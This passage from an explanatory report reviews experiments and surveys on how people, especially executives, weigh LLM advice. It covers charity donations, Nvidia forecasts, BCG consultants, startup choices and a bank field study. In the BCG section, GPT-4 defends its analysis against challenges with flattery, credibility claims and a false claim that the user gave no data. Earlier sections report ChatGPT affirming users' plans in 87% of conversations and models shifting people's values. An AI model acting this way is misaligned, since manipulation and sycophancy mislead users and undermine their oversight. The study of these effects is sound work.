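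Average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. A modest effect is possible, since the figures are compatible with ChatGPT lowering donations by up to about £10, but there is no sign that the much better ratings led to more influence.

The advice itself explains some of this. When advisors suggested an amount, ChatGPT's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisors' £35.90, so following either would have led to similar donations. ChatGPT also seldom gave people a reason to reconsider. It affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, and never openly challenged them, which human advisors did in only 3% of conversations. People who found their advisor more sycophantic also found it less manipulative, whether it was a person or a model.

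Only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed that they had, which could have made the comparison less clear. The main results were the same among those who believed it. A lottery donation is also an unusual decision, because people know better than any advisor how generous they want to be. The paper cites research by Luettgau and colleagues in which many people reported following an AI's personal advice. An executive asking about an unfamiliar tax rule has much less of an opinion to rely on than someone deciding how much to give to charity.

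A model can also influence people who don't think especially well of it. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to write advice for strangers facing real dilemmas. For one dilemma, most participants could first discuss it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value. A comparison group read a fixed list of AI-written considerations instead.

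Immediately after the conversation, people who had talked to a model put more emphasis on personal interests, such as achievement, relative to obligations to others. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model. It had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, and people's ratings of the model did not predict how much they shifted. Rahman and colleagues measured what people said they valued, which may not carry over into what they would do. Still, a manager who discusses a redundancy with an LLM and decides within the hour would be deciding when such a shift was strongest. The weight of advice would not capture this shift, because the model never recommended anything.

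A company that surveys its managers about an AI tool will therefore learn whether they like it, but not how much it affects their decisions. To measure that, the company would have to record what the managers intended to do before they consulted the tool.

### Which older findings carry over

The verdicts below apply to students and members of the public. Those that rest on one or two experiments could easily change.

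| Older finding | Evidence with LLMs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People give advice too little weight | True of Zhang's students; Fu and Hanaki's gave ChatGPT slightly too much | Carries over in one study, reversed in the other |
| Advice gets more weight when it comes from an algorithm | ChatGPT got more weight than peers, but no more than experts | Carries over for peers only |
| Knowing an advisor's reasons increases the weight of advice | No significant increase for Zhang or for Krügel and colleagues | Does not carry over so far |
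| People rely less on an algorithm after seeing its mistakes | Zhang's students did, but treated a supposed expert's mistakes much the same | Carries over, without a special penalty for AI |
| People follow an automated aid when it is wrong | Shaw and Nave's participants usually did, if they had chosen to consult it | Carries over |
| Agreement makes people more confident | Confidence rose with the default chatbot in Batista and Griffiths' game | Carries over |
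| Powerful people take less advice | None of these experiments measured or varied power | Untested |
| Good advice improves later unaided estimates | None of these experiments tested this | Untested |

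## Experiments with executives, managers and consultants

Executives usually know more than students about the questions they ask an LLM, which could change how they use its advice. A few experiments have recruited executives, managers or consultants, and one closely resembles the sales director's situation.

### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports an experiment with about 300 managers and executives. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) says each participant saw a chart of the recent share price of Nvidia, an AI chipmaker whose shares had risen steeply. Everyone privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone, after which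 everyone made a second forecast.

The two groups started with similar forecasts. People who consulted ChatGPT raised theirs by $5.11 on average, while people who talked to their peers lowered theirs by $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts were less accurate than their first, and the peer groups' forecasts had improved. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers treat as a sign of overconfidence, while the peer groups became less likely to do so.

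Because the assignment was random, we can be fairly confident that the two kinds of consultation caused the forecasts to diverge. The accuracy result is much weaker than 300 participants would suggest, because they were all forecasting the same share. Raising the forecasts made them worse and lowering them made them better, so the price presumably ended up below most of them. If Nvidia had had a better month, the same revisions could have made ChatGPT look like the better advisor, so we learn very little about which kind of consultation leads to better forecasts.

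The experiment had no control group that made a second forecast without consulting anyone. People may become more optimistic just by thinking about a rising chart again. If so, ChatGPT caused less than the full $5.11 rise, and the peer discussions lowered forecasts by more than $2.20.

The comparison also changed two things at once, because the people who talked with colleagues had a different source of advice and also had other people in the room. Someone in a group hears several forecasts, and averaging them tends to cancel out individual errors even if nobody present knows much about chips. Averaging alone would have left the group's mean unchanged, so it can't explain the $2.20 fall, but it could explain some of the gain in accuracy. The researchers suggest that people may also tone down a bold forecast to avoid looking naive in front of colleagues. They could have separated these effects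 by adding groups that discussed the share with access to ChatGPT, or individuals who read one colleague's forecast by themselves.

Decimals are a doubtful measure of confidence, because an executive who copies ChatGPT's suggestion of $143.70 can add decimals to her forecast without feeling any surer of it. The researchers may still be right about overconfidence, since Shaw and Nave found it by asking chatbot users directly about their confidence.

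### Too much weight or bad advice

Parra-Moyano and colleagues think that executives deferred to ChatGPT partly because its answers were detailed and confident. To test this, we would need to know what price ChatGPT gave each executive, because the average rise of $5.11 in their forecasts doesn't show how far they moved toward its figure. If that figure was typically $15 above their first forecast, they moved 0.34 of the way, which is an ordinary weight to give another person's advice. If it was typically $6 above, they moved 0.85 of the way and nearly adopted it.

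LLMs tend to be optimistic about shares that have been rising. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to rank the stocks from 1,283 past contests in which people had ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the next week. They gave the model twelve weeks of returns for each stock but no company names, so that it couldn't use knowledge of what happened next. Like the human contestants, it favoured stocks that had recently done well. Those stocks tended to fall back, so the model's rankings were slightly worse than random ones.

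Chen and colleagues also picked 500 combinations of a stock and a month between 1926 and 2023. They gave GPT-4o ten years of monthly returns for each stock and asked it to forecast the next month. Its forecasts averaged 2.0%, while the returns it had been shown averaged 1.38% and the actual returns for the forecast month averaged 1.12%.

The researchers also asked for a range that would contain the outcome 80% of the time, and GPT-4o's range contained it 69% of the time. A range taken directly from the historical returns would have contained it 78% of the time. Returns were above the model's range 19% of the time and below it 11% of the time, so the model was too optimistic about the average month but underestimated how often a share rises sharply. In a 2024 version of the paper, which used 10,000 combinations, Chen and colleagues found that the model's range contained the outcome 76.9% of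 the time, so how narrow the ranges are may depend on the details of the test.

The most effective prompt reduced the model's tendency to predict that trends would continue by only about 30%. It had the model reflect on a well-known paper about investors who expect the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced similar forecasts for the market as a whole.

The model's general optimism seems too small to explain the Nvidia result, since an excess of 0.9 percentage points a month is only about 90 cents on a $100 share. But Nvidia's price had risen steeply, and a model that extends recent trends could have forecast a much higher price than the executives did. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green, adds that LLMs extended trends in the overall market more strongly than human investors did. The executives had also committed to a forecast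 of their own, which usually makes people hold on to it. It therefore seems more likely that they gave ordinary weight to biased advice, although they may also have deferred to ChatGPT more than usual.

Even if the executives gave ChatGPT's advice no more weight than people usually give advice, that could still have been too much. The version in the experiment had no live market data. If it extrapolated from Nvidia's past rise and the executives did the same, their errors were correlated, and the best weight may have been close to zero.

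Missing information may explain much of the optimism. Boing Boing, a news site, describes a Harvard Business School study in which ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek evaluated about 5,000 Chinese companies. ChatGPT's price forecasts were 12.5% higher than DeepSeek's, and its errors were 13% larger. When the researchers gave ChatGPT Chinese news coverage, much of it negative, its excess optimism disappeared. *Can ChatGPT reduce human financial analysts' optimistic biases?* (2024) reports that ChatGPT's forecasts of large Chinese companies' financial results corrected the optimism of human analysts. An executive who marks down every LLM forecast will therefore sometimes make a good one worse, and would do better to check what recent information the model had.

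A finance director should also be wary of her own sense of the risks. Markus' Academy cites a survey by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey in which executives gave ranges that were meant to contain stock market returns 80% of the time, but only 36% of the outcomes fell inside them. The comparison with GPT-4o's 69% is loose, because the executives were forecasting the whole market and GPT-4o was forecasting single shares. But she might reasonably use an LLM's range to widen her own, even if she distrusts its central forecast.

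### Executives who read about an AI's advice

Before executives had LLM chatbots, researchers studied their reactions to AI advice by describing it to them. Keding and Meissner (2021), in *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, gave 150 senior executives a short written scenario about investing in research and development. They concluded that AI-based advice changes what executives choose and skews how they see the outcome.

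The title calls this overreliance, but overreliance is hard to demonstrate with a vignette. The investment is hypothetical, so there is no outcome to show whether following the advice was a mistake. Executives who invest more because an AI recommends it may be giving sound advice the weight it deserves. They also risk nothing by agreeing with an imaginary system, whereas a real investment would come out of a company budget.

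Meissner and Keding also studied how differently 140 senior executives in the United States responded to the same AI advice. According to MIT Sloan, the executives all read that an AI system for evaluating business opportunities had recommended the same investment in a new technology. They then said how likely they would be to invest and how much they would commit. Meissner told ESCP Business School that some executives invested up to 18% more than others, depending on their decision-making style.

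The advice may have caused little of that difference in investment. Everyone received the same recommendation, and an executive who likes bold investments would probably have invested more than the others even without it. To show that decision-making style affects how people use AI advice, the researchers would have needed executives of each style who received no recommendation. The study does confirm that a company can't predict one executive's response from the average response.

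Nobody could question the AI systems in these vignettes about their verdicts. An executive can ask an LLM to defend its recommendation, but this check is less reliable than it sounds.

### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study by Randazzo, Kellogg, Lifshitz and colleagues in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and studied what happened when consultants questioned the model's analysis or asked it to justify itself.

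At first, GPT-4 gave more statistics and other information to support its original conclusion. If the consultant pressed further, it added apologies, flattery and assurances about its effort and transparency, but kept the conclusion. If the questions continued, it used a wider range of rhetoric, including claims about its credibility, further logical arguments and attempts to build rapport. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion, then told the consultant, "it seems you did not provide any financial data". The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

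Walsh refers to 72 consultants in the study, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, refers to 244. Most likely, 244 consultants did the task with GPT-4 and 72 of them, about 30%, tried to validate its output. The 4,339 prompts probably came from the larger group, because that would be about 18 per consultant, compared with about 60 if they all came from the 72.

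Skills4Good AI, which publishes a newsletter on using AI at work, reports 132 validation attempts. If that count is right, the consultants who tried averaged fewer than two attempts each, so only a minority of them can have pushed GPT-4 through all three stages. The 172 consultants who apparently never challenged GPT-4 may be a bigger concern, unless they checked its claims against the case materials themselves.

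It is also unclear how many consultants changed their minds. Randazzo says that people end up persuaded or "beaten down enough" to accept the output, but Walsh does not report how many recommendations changed after a challenge. Fortune (2026) reports that some consultants asked the AI to check its own work and were convinced when it confidently justified a wrong answer, but does not report how often this happened.

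BCG reported in 2023 that consultants who used GPT-4 for business problem solving did 23% worse than those who worked without it, though those who used it for a creative task did about 40% better. The persuasion study seems to draw on the same experiment, so there is good evidence that the model's advice misled consultants. But its first answer could have misled them, before anyone challenged it. To measure the effect of the model's rhetoric when challenged, researchers would need to compare GPT-4 with a version that answers challenges briefly and neutrally.

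How the consultants worked with the model also seems to have mattered. Fortune describes "centaurs", who kept control of the analysis and judged the AI's contributions themselves, and "cyborgs", who refined their work in constant back-and-forth with it. "Self-automators" engaged with it much less. According to a summary of the article, *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, 14% were centaurs, 60% were cyborgs and 27% were self-automators, and the centaurs were the most accurate. The consultants chose these approaches themselves, so the centaurs may have been more accurate because better analysts preferred to stay in control.

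Both the cyborgs and the centaurs produced more persuasive reports than the self-automators. This should worry the executives who read such reports, because a cyborg persuaded by the model's answers to recommend the wrong brand may make a more convincing case for it to a client than a consultant who pasted in the first answer.

GPT-4 kept defending its answers, which seems to contradict the evidence that LLMs agree with their users too readily. Perhaps a model tends to give way when the user states her own view, and to defend its answer when she only asks whether it is sure. If so, the sales director will get a lower forecast by saying that 140,000 sets feels too high, and more reasons for 140,000 by asking the LLM to double-check, but neither reply will show whether the forecast is right.

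Downes, a commentator on education and technology, objects that the study used a model from 2023 and that the task may not have a correct answer. He also points out that a business student might defend an analysis against a professor in much the same way. The objection about the correct answer has some force, since the right brand in an invented case is whichever one its writers intended. But consultants with and without GPT-4 were judged by the same standard, and those with it did worse, so the standard can't explain the difference.

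His point about the model's age is harder to answer. Models have become much better at business analysis since 2023, and a current one might well pick the intended brand. If it did, a firm defence of its answer would help a consultant who was about to abandon the right choice. When current models get a problem wrong, they may defend their answer more skilfully than GPT-4 did, or change it more readily. Researchers would have to repeat the study to find out.

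### Explanations and rejected innovations

The consultants had to ask GPT-4 for a justification, but many business tools supply one with every recommendation. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such justifications in a field experiment where 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations. One group worked without AI, another saw only the AI's recommendations, and a third saw the recommendations with written reasons. Comparing the last two groups can isolate the effect of the reasons, whereas the Nvidia experiment couldn't isolate the effect of ChatGPT.

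Lane and colleagues studied 3,002 screening decisions, about 13 per person, and found that the explanations made evaluators rely on the AI more. They call this an oversight paradox because companies often ask for explanations in the hope that staff will catch the AI's mistakes.

According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, evaluators who saw explanations were especially likely to follow the AI's recommendations to reject ideas, even when those recommendations were wrong. As a result, they turned down substantially more ideas that an independent expert panel thought should advance. Lane and colleagues worry that explanations may lead evaluators to reject unconventional ideas with high potential.

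"Wrong" here means that the panel disagreed, and experts can misjudge unconventional ideas too. Even so, it is especially hard for a company to discover that it rejected a good idea, because the idea usually disappears without causing the losses that would eventually expose a bad idea it had funded, and the AI's record continues to look fine.

Neither Zhang nor Krügel and colleagues found that adding reasons had this effect. The difference may come from the tasks, since Krügel and colleagues' participants considered one famous dilemma, while Lane and colleagues' evaluators assessed a series of unfamiliar proposals. An evaluator in a hurry can use a ready-made reason to finish the form. An LLM can also nearly always write a credible rejection of an early-stage idea, because plausible faults in such ideas are easy to find.

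In the first version of *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues reported that screeners with AI assistance were more likely to fail proposals, especially on subjective criteria. An executive committee that uses an LLM to narrow 200 proposals to 20 might therefore want to read a few of the rejected ones without seeing the LLM's reasons.

### Choosing a start-up under time pressure

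Executives often turn to an LLM because they are short of time. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026) tested whether using one helps. They recruited people online who said they had held a position with responsibility for business strategy, and analysed the results of 348. These participants were on average 42 years old, with 13 years of experience in their field. 110 described themselves as top-level employees and 133 as managers.

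Participants watched crowdfunding videos for two real products, a water bottle with a filter and a device for charging and storing gadgets at a power socket. They listed the pros and cons of each and then chose the one they expected to be more successful. The bottle had raised its money, reached its backers on time and gone on sale elsewhere, while the charging device had done none of these. Some participants could question GPT-4o, which had transcripts of both videos. Some had only three minutes to evaluate each product and 20 seconds to choose.

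| | Chose correctly without GPT-4o | Chose correctly with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 62% | 66% |
| Time limit | 54% | 65% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. With the timed and untimed groups combined, 65% of people with GPT-4o chose correctly, compared with 58% of people without it. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about 3 points worse to 18 points better, so the chatbot could be useless or quite helpful. The experiment also has the same weakness as the Nvidia experiment, because everyone judged a single pair of products.

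The chatbot did change how people described the choice. Without a time limit, people who used it covered an average of 9.4 kinds of consideration, such as costs and market size, compared with 4.1 for people without it. Under time pressure, the figures were 4.2 and 3.2. But the researchers had told the chatbot to use only what was in the videos, so the longer lists contained no outside information. An executive whose LLM can look up competitors and customer reviews might gain more.

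GPT-4o also made people feel more rushed. Under the time limit, people rated time pressure at 5.6 on average with the chatbot and 4.3 without it, and those with the chatbot reported more information overload. People with the chatbot also felt less ownership of their lists of pros and cons and remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves. Under the time limit they recalled 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.0 for people who had worked alone. An executive who may later have to explain her decision would be better off with four reasons she understands and remembers than with nine she has pasted into a document.

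Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found a clearer benefit in a larger experiment with 976 managers recruited online. The managers learned a strategy framework and applied it to a business problem. Some had no AI, some had GPT-4o, and some had a system of three specialised AI assistants built around the framework. Managers who used either kind of AI became more confident in their strategies and expected them to be more successful. On average, experts rated the strategies developed with GPT-4o as modestly better than those developed without AI, but saw no improvement from the specialised system.

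### Whether seniority protects against overreliance

See and colleagues' research on power suggests that executives will give an LLM's advice less weight than other people would. None of the experiments with executives and managers compared how much weight senior and junior people gave the same LLM's advice, so they can't confirm this. They do provide some evidence on experience and expertise, which often accompany seniority.

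The evidence on expertise and experience is mixed. In Ayoubi and colleagues' study, the AI's written reasons influenced subjective judgments at every level of expertise. In Camuffo and colleagues' experiment, experienced managers produced better strategies with the specialised system and did not become overconfident, while highly educated participants, such as those with doctorates, became more confident without producing better strategies. The finding about experience is encouraging, but it applies to a system that few executives have. Some differences will also appear by chance when researchers compare several subgroups.

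Knowing the subject probably protects people from an LLM's mistakes more than rank does. A chief executive who has sold garden furniture for twenty years may see at once that an LLM has confused orders with deliveries. She lacks that advantage when forecasting Nvidia's share price, and may not notice that she has left her area of expertise. High rank could even make matters worse if it means fewer people check her work. A partner will probably read a junior consultant's report before the client does, but subordinates may hesitate to question a conclusion their chief executive reached with an LLM.

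There is very little evidence on senior executives, and none of the participants in these experiments had to defend a choice to a board. Researchers specifically describe only two samples as senior executives, the 150 and the 140 people in Keding and Meissner's work, and these samples are similar enough that they may overlap. Those participants read about an imaginary AI system before ChatGPT existed. The Nvidia experiment did use ChatGPT, but it mixed executives with other managers and asked them about a company they didn't run. The consultants at BCG advise executives, and for many of the managers in the online experiments, the only evidence of seniority was their own description of their jobs.

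In a better experiment, researchers would ask 100 executives to forecast twenty figures for their own companies, such as next quarter's orders, and to revise their forecasts after a short break. Half would see an LLM's forecasts before revising, and the researchers would save those forecasts. After a few months, the researchers could compare all the forecasts with the outcomes to measure how much weight the executives had given the advice and how much it had deserved. With 2,000 outcomes instead of one share price, a bad month for a single company would hardly affect the result.

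## Surveys of executives and field studies in companies

In August 2026 Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 American office workers who use AI in their jobs. About a third of the executives said they trust AI more than their own judgment, twice the share among employees who don't manage anyone. Laboratory research on power would have led us to expect a lower share among executives.

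### Who trusts AI more than themselves

*Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) gives the results by rank, where "individual contributors" are employees who don't manage anyone.

| Rank | Number of people | Trust AI more than their own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | 503 | 32.8% |
| Managers | 1,547 | 34.8% |
| Individual contributors | 2,952 | 16.3% |

Everyone worked at a company with at least 100 employees. The executives included vice presidents, owners and founders as well as top officers such as chief executives.

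If this were a random sample, the margin of error for the executives would be about 4 percentage points. The gap between executives and individual contributors is far too large to be chance, but the gap between executives and managers could be. So the divide is between people who manage others and people who don't, and trust doesn't seem to keep rising with seniority. Age may explain some of it. Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, points out that the youngest workers are more sceptical of AI, and they are also less likely to be managers.

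The survey answers are hard to turn into a weight of advice. Our sales director might trust an LLM more than herself on tax rules and less on what her customers want, but she has to give one answer for both. If she thinks the LLM's errors are typically smaller than hers and unrelated to them, she should give its forecasts a weight above 0.5. But she might say she trusts it more and still move only 30% of the way toward its forecast. As Peck notes, Charter didn't measure whether executives follow AI's advice when they make consequential decisions.

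The Charter report calls this result "cognitive offloading", meaning the use of tools such as AI to reduce mental effort, and says executives do it more than anyone. The trust question can't establish that, because people can trust a tool more than themselves and still think hard about its advice. Some of the 32.8% may also have a realistic view of their own judgment, since the business owners in Bloom and colleagues' study would have predicted their sales slightly better by repeating last quarter's figure.

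The survey also left out people who don't use AI, and many senior executives rarely or never use it. Suppose a quarter of all executives and half of individual contributors don't use AI, and none of these non-users trust it over themselves. The share who trust AI over themselves would then fall to about 25% of all executives and about 8% of all individual contributors. Surveying only users therefore probably makes trust in AI look more common than it is at every rank. If executives are more likely to be users, it also makes the relative gap between the ranks look smaller.

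### Surveys by companies that sell software

Many of the other figures about executives and AI come from companies that sell to executives. Workiva, which makes financial reporting software, surveyed 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top executives. According to Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), 84% of the executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review. Yet 26% said internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached the board or people outside the company.

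The 84% figure comes from a question about AI output in annual reports, according to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*. It includes executives who were only somewhat confident, and they may still want a person to check the accounts.

Workiva describes the two results as a disconnect between what executives believe and what the evidence shows. The two answers overlap less than that suggests. Because 84% and 26% add up to 110%, at least 10% of the executives gave both answers, and at most 26% did. An executive can reasonably be somewhat confident in a system that has made one known mistake. A company that never audits its AI output won't find errors in it, so the companies reporting problems may be the most careful ones.

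Workiva's finance chief says in the same release that her counterparts "need platforms that connect AI to trusted, auditable data". Workiva sells such platforms, and findings that executives trust AI too much and that errors reach investors give companies a reason to buy them. The figures may still be accurate, but Workiva chose the questions and which answers to put in the headline.

IBM, which sells AI systems and tools for governing them, paid the polling company Censuswide to survey 3,221 executives at large organisations in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Four in five said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year, according to *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026). An "incident" can be much milder than an error that internal auditors find in a published document,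 and hearing about problems is part of a senior leader's job. The gap between IBM's 80% and Workiva's 26% therefore reflects differences in the questions more than how often AI goes wrong.

The most striking claims come from one of the smallest samples, a survey of 200 British business leaders by the research agency 3Gem, reported by the technology news site Futurism. Of these leaders, 62% said they used AI to make most decisions, 46% said they relied on its advice more than on their colleagues', and 70% said they second-guessed their own ideas when AI disagreed. Reconsidering an idea is sensible when a decent advisor disagrees. It becomes overreliance only if leaders then give up ideas that were better than the AI's.

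EconoTimes' *Confluent Director Says 62% of Executives Use AI in Decisions* appears to report the same figures, along with a finding that 91% of executives would feel more confident with access to real-time insights. Confluent sells software that delivers data in real time. The article says the 62% use AI to make decisions but leaves out the word "most", which makes the claim much weaker.

The software company SAS also commissioned a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that about three-quarters trusted generative AI, which includes LLMs, but only 66% trusted AI agents, which can act on their own. Nearly 90% said agents already played some part in their organisations' decisions. So agents influence decisions in some organisations whose decision-makers say they don't trust them.

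Comparisons within one survey are probably more reliable than the headline percentages, since everyone answered the same question. In Workiva's survey, 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in unreviewed AI output, compared with 76% of practitioners. Charter also found that senior people trust AI more, although the gap in its survey was twice as large.

### Unclear ownership

If executives take AI's advice more readily than their staff do, it matters who has to answer for the result. The Conference Board, a business research organisation with corporate members, surveyed 775 leaders in several countries and interviewed 20. In the survey, 37% said that ownership of AI-related leadership decisions was unclear or inconsistent where they worked (Sugue, 2026, *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says*). The Conference Board doesn't sell AI software, so it had less reason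 than Workiva or IBM to find a problem, although it does advise its members on leadership.

Of the leaders whose organisations had highly integrated AI, 85% reported clear ownership or formal governance, compared with 26% of those whose organisations were still exploring it. Organisations may work out who is responsible as they gain experience. Alternatively, well-run organisations may integrate AI and establish governance sooner, or leaders who are proud of their AI programme may describe its governance generously.

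A survey by Pearl Meyer, a consultancy that advises boards on pay and leadership, found that directors and executives disagree about who is responsible for AI. Pearl Meyer's *Boards say the C-suite owns the AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree* reports that 90% of boards placed responsibility with top executives, while the executives were divided among senior leaders, business units and heads of functions. Fortune (2026) adds that 45% of board members, but only 22% of top executives, counted clear ownership and decision rights among the three most important factors in being ready for AI. The survey covered just over 100 people, so if the sample was evenly split between the two groups, the true gap on this question could be anywhere from about 5 to about 40 percentage points.

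In Bovens's terms, these boards believe they know which actor will have to explain an AI-related decision, but the actors are less sure. However, neither survey was specifically about advice. A leader who says ownership is unclear may be thinking of who chooses the software or who approves a chatbot for customers. When the sales director asks an LLM for a forecast and orders 112,000 sets, the decision is fairly obviously the director's.

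### How answers and behaviour come apart

Self-reports can overstate reliance. Executives are under pressure to adopt AI, and they may say they trust it to sound up to date. Reinecke and Weis (2025) interviewed 15 executives and AI experts for *The augmented executive*, and some said they felt pressure to adopt AI from investors or from a fear of missing out. People can also like an advisor without following its advice, as the charity experiment showed.

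Charter's researchers also looked at workers who hide their use of AI, and these workers were more likely to experience burnout, according to International Business Times' *Executives Are Twice As Likely As Workers To Trust AI* (2026). WalkMe, which sells software that helps employees use other software, commissioned a survey of 2,037 working Americans. Fortune (2026) reports that 32.5% admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% a year earlier, and 28.3% admitted to having pretended in a meeting to know about AI. The drop may mean that fewer people pass off AI work as their own, or that fewer are willing to admit it. Executives may be especially likely to hide their use, because they have more to lose than most by admitting that a chatbot wrote their strategy.

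People can also rely on AI without knowing it. A chief executive might truthfully say that she never asks an LLM for advice, although her planner drafted the forecast with one and her lawyer used another to summarise the contract.

The interviews suggest that much of AI's influence comes before executives make a choice. Reinecke and Weis found that executives used AI in strategic decisions mostly to prepare material such as board reports and sales forecasts. One had used an LLM to look for promising business prospects. Fewer described AI recommending a particular choice, although one showed the researchers a system that recommended how many people to hire in the coming year. If an LLM picks the five markets that an executive then chooses between, she may think of the choice as entirely her own, so asking whether she trusts AI more than her own judgment would not reveal its influence.

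Logs of what people type are more reliable than their memories of it. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) analysed more than 100,000 conversations with Copilot, its AI assistant for office software, and classed 49% as supporting cognitive work such as analysing information and solving problems. Microsoft has an interest in the result because it sells Copilot. The logs also record only what people asked, not whether they took the answer or what they would have done without it.

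### Why powerful people might still trust AI

In See and colleagues' experiments, feeling powerful made people give advice less weight. In Charter's survey, executives and managers, who have more power than individual contributors, reported more trust in AI. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the experiments measured how much people changed their judgments after hearing another person's advice, while the survey measured what people say about AI in general. It still seems odd that the people who should be surest of their own judgment are more likely to rank it below a machine's.

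One explanation is that executives don't lose status by asking an LLM. Tost and colleagues think powerful people treat expert advice partly as a contest over who is right. A chief executive can ask a chatbot what a convertible bond is without anyone knowing, whereas asking her finance director might be embarrassing. If this explanation is correct, power should reduce the weight she gives her colleagues' advice and have little effect on the weight she gives an LLM's. This would fit the finding that 46% of British business leaders said they rely on AI more than on colleagues, but those leaders might equally have found the AI faster or better informed.

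Brian Elliott, who co-wrote the Charter report, offers an explanation based on the kind of work executives do. He told Peck that they have to answer many questions quickly, and that AI is good at producing an executive summary but worse at solving the specific problem an individual contributor faces. An engineer who asks for code finds out the same afternoon if it doesn't run, whereas a vice president who asks for two pages on the Brazilian market may never discover which sentences were wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm when they see its errors, so executives may trust AI more partly because they see fewer of its mistakes.

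Elliott also described technology executives who use AI to build a prototype over a weekend and then expect their teams to turn it into a working product quickly. These executives see what AI did well but don't appreciate how much harder the remaining work is.

The samples also differ. See and colleagues gave participants advice whether they wanted it or not, and chose at random who would feel powerful. Charter surveyed people who already used AI, either by choice or because their employers required it. An executive who finds AI unhelpful can usually stop using it and drop out of the sample, while a junior employee may have to keep using a tool she distrusts. This could produce higher trust among executives even if power had no effect on how people weigh advice.

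We could separate these explanations by giving executives and junior staff at the same company identical advice, labelling half of it as a colleague's and half as an LLM's, and comparing how much each group changes its answers. If status matters, executives should discount the colleague's advice more than the LLM's. If the difference between the groups comes from their work or from who uses AI, it should shrink when everyone answers the same questions and non-users take part too.

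### A banker between the AI and the customer

Field experiments avoid many of these problems because researchers can see what people do when money is at stake. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. They wanted to know whether customers would follow an AI's advice more readily if a banker had the final say over it. Having a person review or approve an AI's output before it takes effect is often called keeping a human in the loop.

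The AI was a statistical model, not an LLM. The researchers trained it on about a million past loans to predict whether a borrower would default, using seven facts such as the borrower's income and the purpose of the loan. Its predictions were right 73% of the time. In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, reassessing each one after seeing the model's risk rating. The researchers drew some of the recommendations at random and paid the bankers €10 for each of those that was correct.

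After seeing the ratings, the bankers moved closer to the AI's advice, but their final recommendations still differed from it in 30% of cases. Their recommendations were on average 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2.

That autumn, research assistants approached customers in two branches. For each of ten loans, the 130 customers in the analysis received €100 to invest or keep. They decided once before getting advice and again afterward. A lottery would give at least a tenth of the participants the real outcome of one of their decisions. One group learned that the advice came from an AI, and another that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group got the same advice as the second but heard only about the banker.

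On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched that advice 79% of the time when a banker was involved and 68% of the time when the AI advised alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the banker's involvement raised the match rate by 15.5 percentage points (95% interval roughly 6 to 25).

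Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice at least as often as those who heard about both the banker and the machine, which suggests that they responded to the human rather than the combination. Yang and colleagues ran a further online experiment in which everyone received identical advice with the same stated accuracy. They concluded that a banker's involvement works mainly by making people feel emotionally comfortable with the advice.

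The effect was 21 points for riskier loans and 9 points for safer ones. The researchers take this as a sign that people want human reassurance most when they are uncertain. That is plausible, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance in a sample this size.

Customers gained by following the advice because seven of the ten recommendations were right. The paper reports that payoffs were about 45% higher for customers who had a banker involved. That figure comes from a logarithmic scale, on which a few near-total losses count very heavily, so the average gain in euros was probably much smaller. If the advice had been bad, the banker's presence would have cost customers money in the same way.

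These were bank customers investing money they had just been given, so the numbers won't carry over to a boardroom, but the risk does. Suppose a finance director takes an LLM's forecast, changes a couple of figures and presents it to the board as her department's work. The directors may well give it more weight than if they had seen the LLM's answer themselves, even if her changes didn't improve it. They would have some reason to feel reassured, since they can question her and hold her to account, but that makes the forecast more accurate only if she checks it.

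### Managers who overrule software

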